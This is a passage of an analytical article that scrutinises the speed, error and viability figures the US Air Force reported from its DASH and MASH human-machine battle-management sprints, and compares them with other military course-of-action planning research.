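DASH 1, in April 2025, covered an earlier decision called Perceive Actionable Entity. The possible actions range from attacking something to rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and a team from the 805th built the tools for American and Canadian battle managers.

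Cannon told Henley that crews with software took, on average, a seventh as long to make decisions as crews in the unaided baseline run. He said the software responded to more than twice as many "dilemmas" as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error", which he considered not bad for a week of coding.

The number of valid solutions could triple only because more solutions were offered, with no change in the share that were valid. Suppose crews offer 25 solutions to ten dilemmas and 20 are valid, while the software offers 75 solutions to 20 dilemmas and 60 are valid. The software has found three times as many valid solutions, but 80% of each side's solutions are valid. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* took the Air Force's claim in this way,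 as more decisions with no loss of quality.

The gain in speed was also much larger than the gain in dilemmas answered. A crew that spent all its time deciding could answer seven times as many dilemmas if it decided seven times as fast. Perhaps the crews weren't given that many dilemmas, or they had other work. For example, if deciding took 58% of a crew's time, doing it seven times as fast would roughly halve the time per dilemma (42 + 58/7 ≈ 50), so the crew would answer about twice as many.

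### DASH 2: several different speeds

DASH 2, in July 2025, covered Match Effectors, the choice of weapon. Capt. Steven Mohan told DefenseScoop that the harder problems needed one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. He said finding all of these together was "a very slow process". Such a combination is close to a course of action, the term Maj. Gen. Claude used for the DASH 2 outputs.

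Ohlund reported that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many solutions. The software's error rates were "commensurate with human error". Officials and participants gave other times that imply much larger speedups.

| Basis | People | Software | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohlund's summary | not given | not given | 16 |
| Crew member's baseline, official software time | about 10 minutes | under 10 seconds | more than 60 |
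| Claude, total time | about 16 minutes for 3 plans | about 8 seconds for 10 plans | 120 |
| Claude, time per plan | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 400 |

The second row combines an estimate Senior Airman Besner Carranza gave DefenseScoop with a time from the U.S. Department of War. Breaking Defense calculated the last figure and led its report with it. That figure measures output, so the software gets credit for writing ten plans even if the commander needs only one.

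Ohlund's lower figure may include more of the job, such as the time an operator takes to read the recommendations and pick one. In that case, a crew that used to take 16 minutes would take one, of which the software would need only a few seconds, and the figure would be the most useful of the four. Ohlund did not explain how the team calculated it.

The figures for the number of plans also don't fit a single calculation. A crew that writes three plans in 16 minutes would write about 11 in an hour, so the vendors that each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour were over 500 times as fast. The thirty-fold increase may be an average that includes tools that produced far fewer solutions, or it may compare the software with several crews working at once.

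### Claude's caution about DASH 2

The official release on DASH 2 quoted Col. Jonathan Zall as saying that the sprint "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Ohlund looked forward to commanders running several "kill chains" at once. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Days later, at a conference in September 2025, Claude told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Claude said somebody would have to check them "for the foreseeable future", and that a person would have to make the decision. The War Zone contrasted this "measured analysis" with the release's enthusiastic tone.

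The two accounts are compatible. The release reported that only about 70% of one vendor's recommendations were valid, but presented this as a problem that a single adjustment would have fixed. Claude treated such errors as a reason to keep people involved. If that vendor was one of the two with more than 6,000 solutions, it produced about 300 per problem, of which about 90 were invalid. Even with that adjustment, an operator could have faced up to 30 invalid recommendations per problem.

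Matching people is also a low standard if people make many mistakes. Neither Claude nor the release gave an error rate for the crews. According to the U.S. Department of War, the final demonstrations compared the speed, quantity and quality of people's work with and without the tools. But it reported accuracy only for the software, so readers cannot tell whether the tools improved the crews' decisions.

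Claude's criticism is credible partly because the general sits on the ABMS team and wanted the project to succeed. Claude expected later versions to make fewer errors, and partly blamed the two-week limit for the errors at DASH 2. The best tool at DASH 3 scored 97% in a sprint of the same length, so its high score did not come from extra time within the sprint.

### MASH: three decisions in a row

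In May 2026 the organisers combined the tasks of the three 2025 sprints in one trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). Each simulation used a separate tool for each decision, and each tool was built by a different team. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote an "orchestrator" program that passed data between the tools, and operators saw the same screen whichever company's software was running.

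The analysis was still under way in July 2026. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that early trends "strongly mirror our previous successes" and showed much faster decisions. Ohlund also saw potential to give commanders more viable options, but gave no viability rate.

The most specific speed figure is still Capt. Adam Sochia's estimate of five or six taskings in the time of one, or 80% to 83% less time per tasking.

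Dr. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in MASH, told Henley that the second week brought "a remarkable increase in the volume and quality" of the plans submitted. She was comparing the second week with the first, so her remark doesn't show how the software compared with people. The operators also served as "expert evaluators" and told the developers sitting behind them what to change, so if they also judged the plans, they were judging the results of their own requests.

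A viability rate for MASH would be hard to compare with the one for DASH 3, because errors accumulate along a chain of tools. If three tools are each right 97% of the time, and if their errors are independent and uncorrected, then the final plan is right 91% of the time (0.97³). At 90% per tool the result is 73%, and at 70% it is 34%. So MASH could have produced a lower rate than DASH 3 with equally good software. People checking the output after each step could recover much of the lost accuracy, but this would take time.

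### The July 2026 sprint

The organisers ran another DASH in July 2026, with tentative dates of 13 to 23 July in the call for proposals reproduced by FedOps (2026). In an official photo caption from 23 July, Henley mentions tools that recommend actions against targets and tools that generate courses of action, so the sprint covered the DASH 3 task again.

Henley (2026) reported on this sprint on 8 September. Its design sounds better than DASH 3's in some ways. The sprint included baseline runs, and Lt. Col. Wesley Schultz, by then commander of the 805th, told Henley that its scenarios included sudden changes in the rules of engagement. Such a change can make a good plan illegal, so it tests whether a tool can discard a plan it has already made.

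The article gives no figures for speed, errors or viability. Frost said the data confirmed that battle managers face the same mental challenges in every domain, and that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's attention. Neither finding helps to check the DASH 3 result.

As of early December 2026, the Air Force does not appear to have released a final analysis of DASH 3 or MASH. It has probably collected the data for a fairly direct check, since both 2026 sprints included generating courses of action.

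### The speed results on one scale

Officials reported some gains as multiples and others as percentages. If software is *k* times faster, in the sense that the job takes 1/*k* of the time, then

time saved = 1 − 1/*k*

| Sprint | Reported speed | Time saved | Reported quality against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | no figure | unknown | "exceeded human ability", a preliminary claim |
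| DASH 1 | 7 times faster | 86% | errors on par |
| DASH 2 | 16 times faster | 94% | error rates similar |
| DASH 3 | up to 90% faster | up to 90% | 97% viable (best tool) against 48% |
| MASH | 5 or 6 taskings in the time of one | 80–83% | no comparison |
| July 2026 | no figure | unknown | no comparison |

On this scale, the 90% from DASH 3 is a ten-fold speedup, between the results of DASH 1 and DASH 2. The percentages make the sprints look more alike than they were. A 19-minute job would take 2 minutes 43 seconds with a seven-fold speedup and 1 minute 11 seconds with a sixteen-fold speedup.

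The figures also describe different things. DASH 1's covers crews using software, DASH 2's and DASH 3's cover machine recommendations, and MASH's is one captain's estimate. They all come from the same programme, so they don't independently confirm one another. Still, large gains appeared in four sprints with different tasks, so a quirk of measurement is unlikely to explain them all.

A large and quantified advantage in quality appeared only at DASH 3.

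### Why DASH 3 might have differed

The DASH 2 results allow a rough guess at what changed. One vendor's recommendations were about 70% valid, and Ohlund said software and people made errors at similar rates. If that vendor was typical and the crews were also right about 70% of the time, the human rate fell 22 points between the sprints, to 48%, and the software's rose 27 points, to 97%. These numbers are only illustrative because the Air Force never published a human rate for DASH 2, but a good explanation should account for both the fall and the rise.

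The unfamiliar problems that Ohlund described to Breaking Defense surely lowered the human rate at DASH 3, but they can't be the whole explanation unless they were much less familiar than those at DASH 2. Several battle managers told DefenseScoop that they found the other services' weapons at DASH 2 challenging, yet people still matched the software there.

A full course of action usually has more parts than a weapon match, so it can fail in more ways. If a crew gets each part right 91% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a two-part answer entirely right 83% of the time and an eight-part plan only 47% of the time. The human rate could therefore have dropped to about 48% because the task was different, even if the crews were no worse at planning.

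But the same arithmetic applies to software, so a longer task can only widen an existing difference in accuracy. A tool that was right on 91% of parts would also score 47%. To score 97% on eight parts, it must get each part right about 99.6% of the time, an error rate of 0.4% per part compared with the crews' 9%.

The 2024 sprint weakly supports the idea that software is relatively good at this task. It had the same task as DASH 3, and Cannon's preliminary claim also favored software.

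Better data preparation accounts well for the rise in the software's rate, because companies struggled with their data at DASH 2 and the winner at DASH 3 had cleaned up all of its data. A single fix would have added 20 points or more to one tool's rate at DASH 2, so a rise from 70% to 97% would not require a breakthrough in planning software.

Weather differences between DASH 2 and DASH 3 are probably a minor factor. The DASH 3 tools may have faced easier weather problems than the DASH 2 problem involving the infrared weapon, but Henley wrote that the simulator could not fully represent weather anywhere in the DASH series, so DASH 2 had the same limitation.

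**A different standard.** Ohlund described the standard as "viability and validity" for DASH 2 and "viability and tactical validity" for DASH 3. The extra word could mean that the judges also began to consider tactics. But a change in strictness alone would raise both the human and software rates or lower both, so it could not move them in opposite directions.

A change in what the judges checked could do so, for example if the DASH 3 judges mostly checked the plans for consistency with the briefing pack.

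Ohlund reported the two sprints differently, describing the errors of "software" in general at DASH 2 but giving the best tool's rate at DASH 3. If, for example, the seven tools at DASH 3 had viability rates of 97%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 35% and 30%, their average would be about 55%, which an official could call similar to the crews' 48%. The best tool at DASH 2 may likewise have beaten the crews by a wide margin that nobody reported.

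The gap most likely arose because long plans with unfamiliar equipment lowered the human rate, careful data preparation raised one company's rate, and the Air Force then reported that company's result. If so, the gap would be smaller for a typical tool, or for crews working on problems they had trained for.

### Plans scored outside the DASH series

Some recent research on machine-generated military plans measures success quite differently. In *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025) describe a method developed at the Swedish Defence Research Agency for positioning up to 16 platoons against an advancing enemy. They divided a Swedish peninsula into 14 areas where fighting might occur, which 16 distinct platoons can occupy in 14¹⁶ ways, or about two billion billion.

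The program starts with 256 varied arrangements of platoons and simulates the fighting that follows from each. It then creates new arrangements by moving one platoon in an arrangement that scored well, or by combining two arrangements in a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding. It adds each new arrangement to the set and drops the worst one. With ten platoons, the program tests about 4,500 of the 14¹⁰ possible arrangements, or roughly one in 64 million.

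An arrangement scores well if the enemy loses a lot of its fighting strength and the defenders lose little of theirs. The program takes the losses in each fight from US Army planning tables. It also applies something like a viability check, discarding any platoon that runs into the enemy before reaching its assigned area and imposing a severe penalty.

Scoring DASH 3 plans this way would separate good plans from merely acceptable ones. It would also treat human and machine plans alike, since the simulation ignores who wrote them. But the scores would only be as reliable as the simulation, which leaves out terrain and weather and moves enemy platoons along fixed routes whatever happens in the fighting. A plan could score very well by exploiting those fixed routes.

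The US Army is also working on ways to test plans in simulation. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an Army Cyber Institute project to let commanders explore courses of action in simulation during a live operation. Early experiments showed both benefits and practical constraints, and Corbett proposes a training strategy to make AI-generated plans feasible at the tactical level.

Neither project measures the share of plans that expert judges would accept, so neither can confirm or contradict the 97% and 48% figures. The mission-analysis test by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues is closer to DASH 3 in method, but it covered an earlier step in planning.
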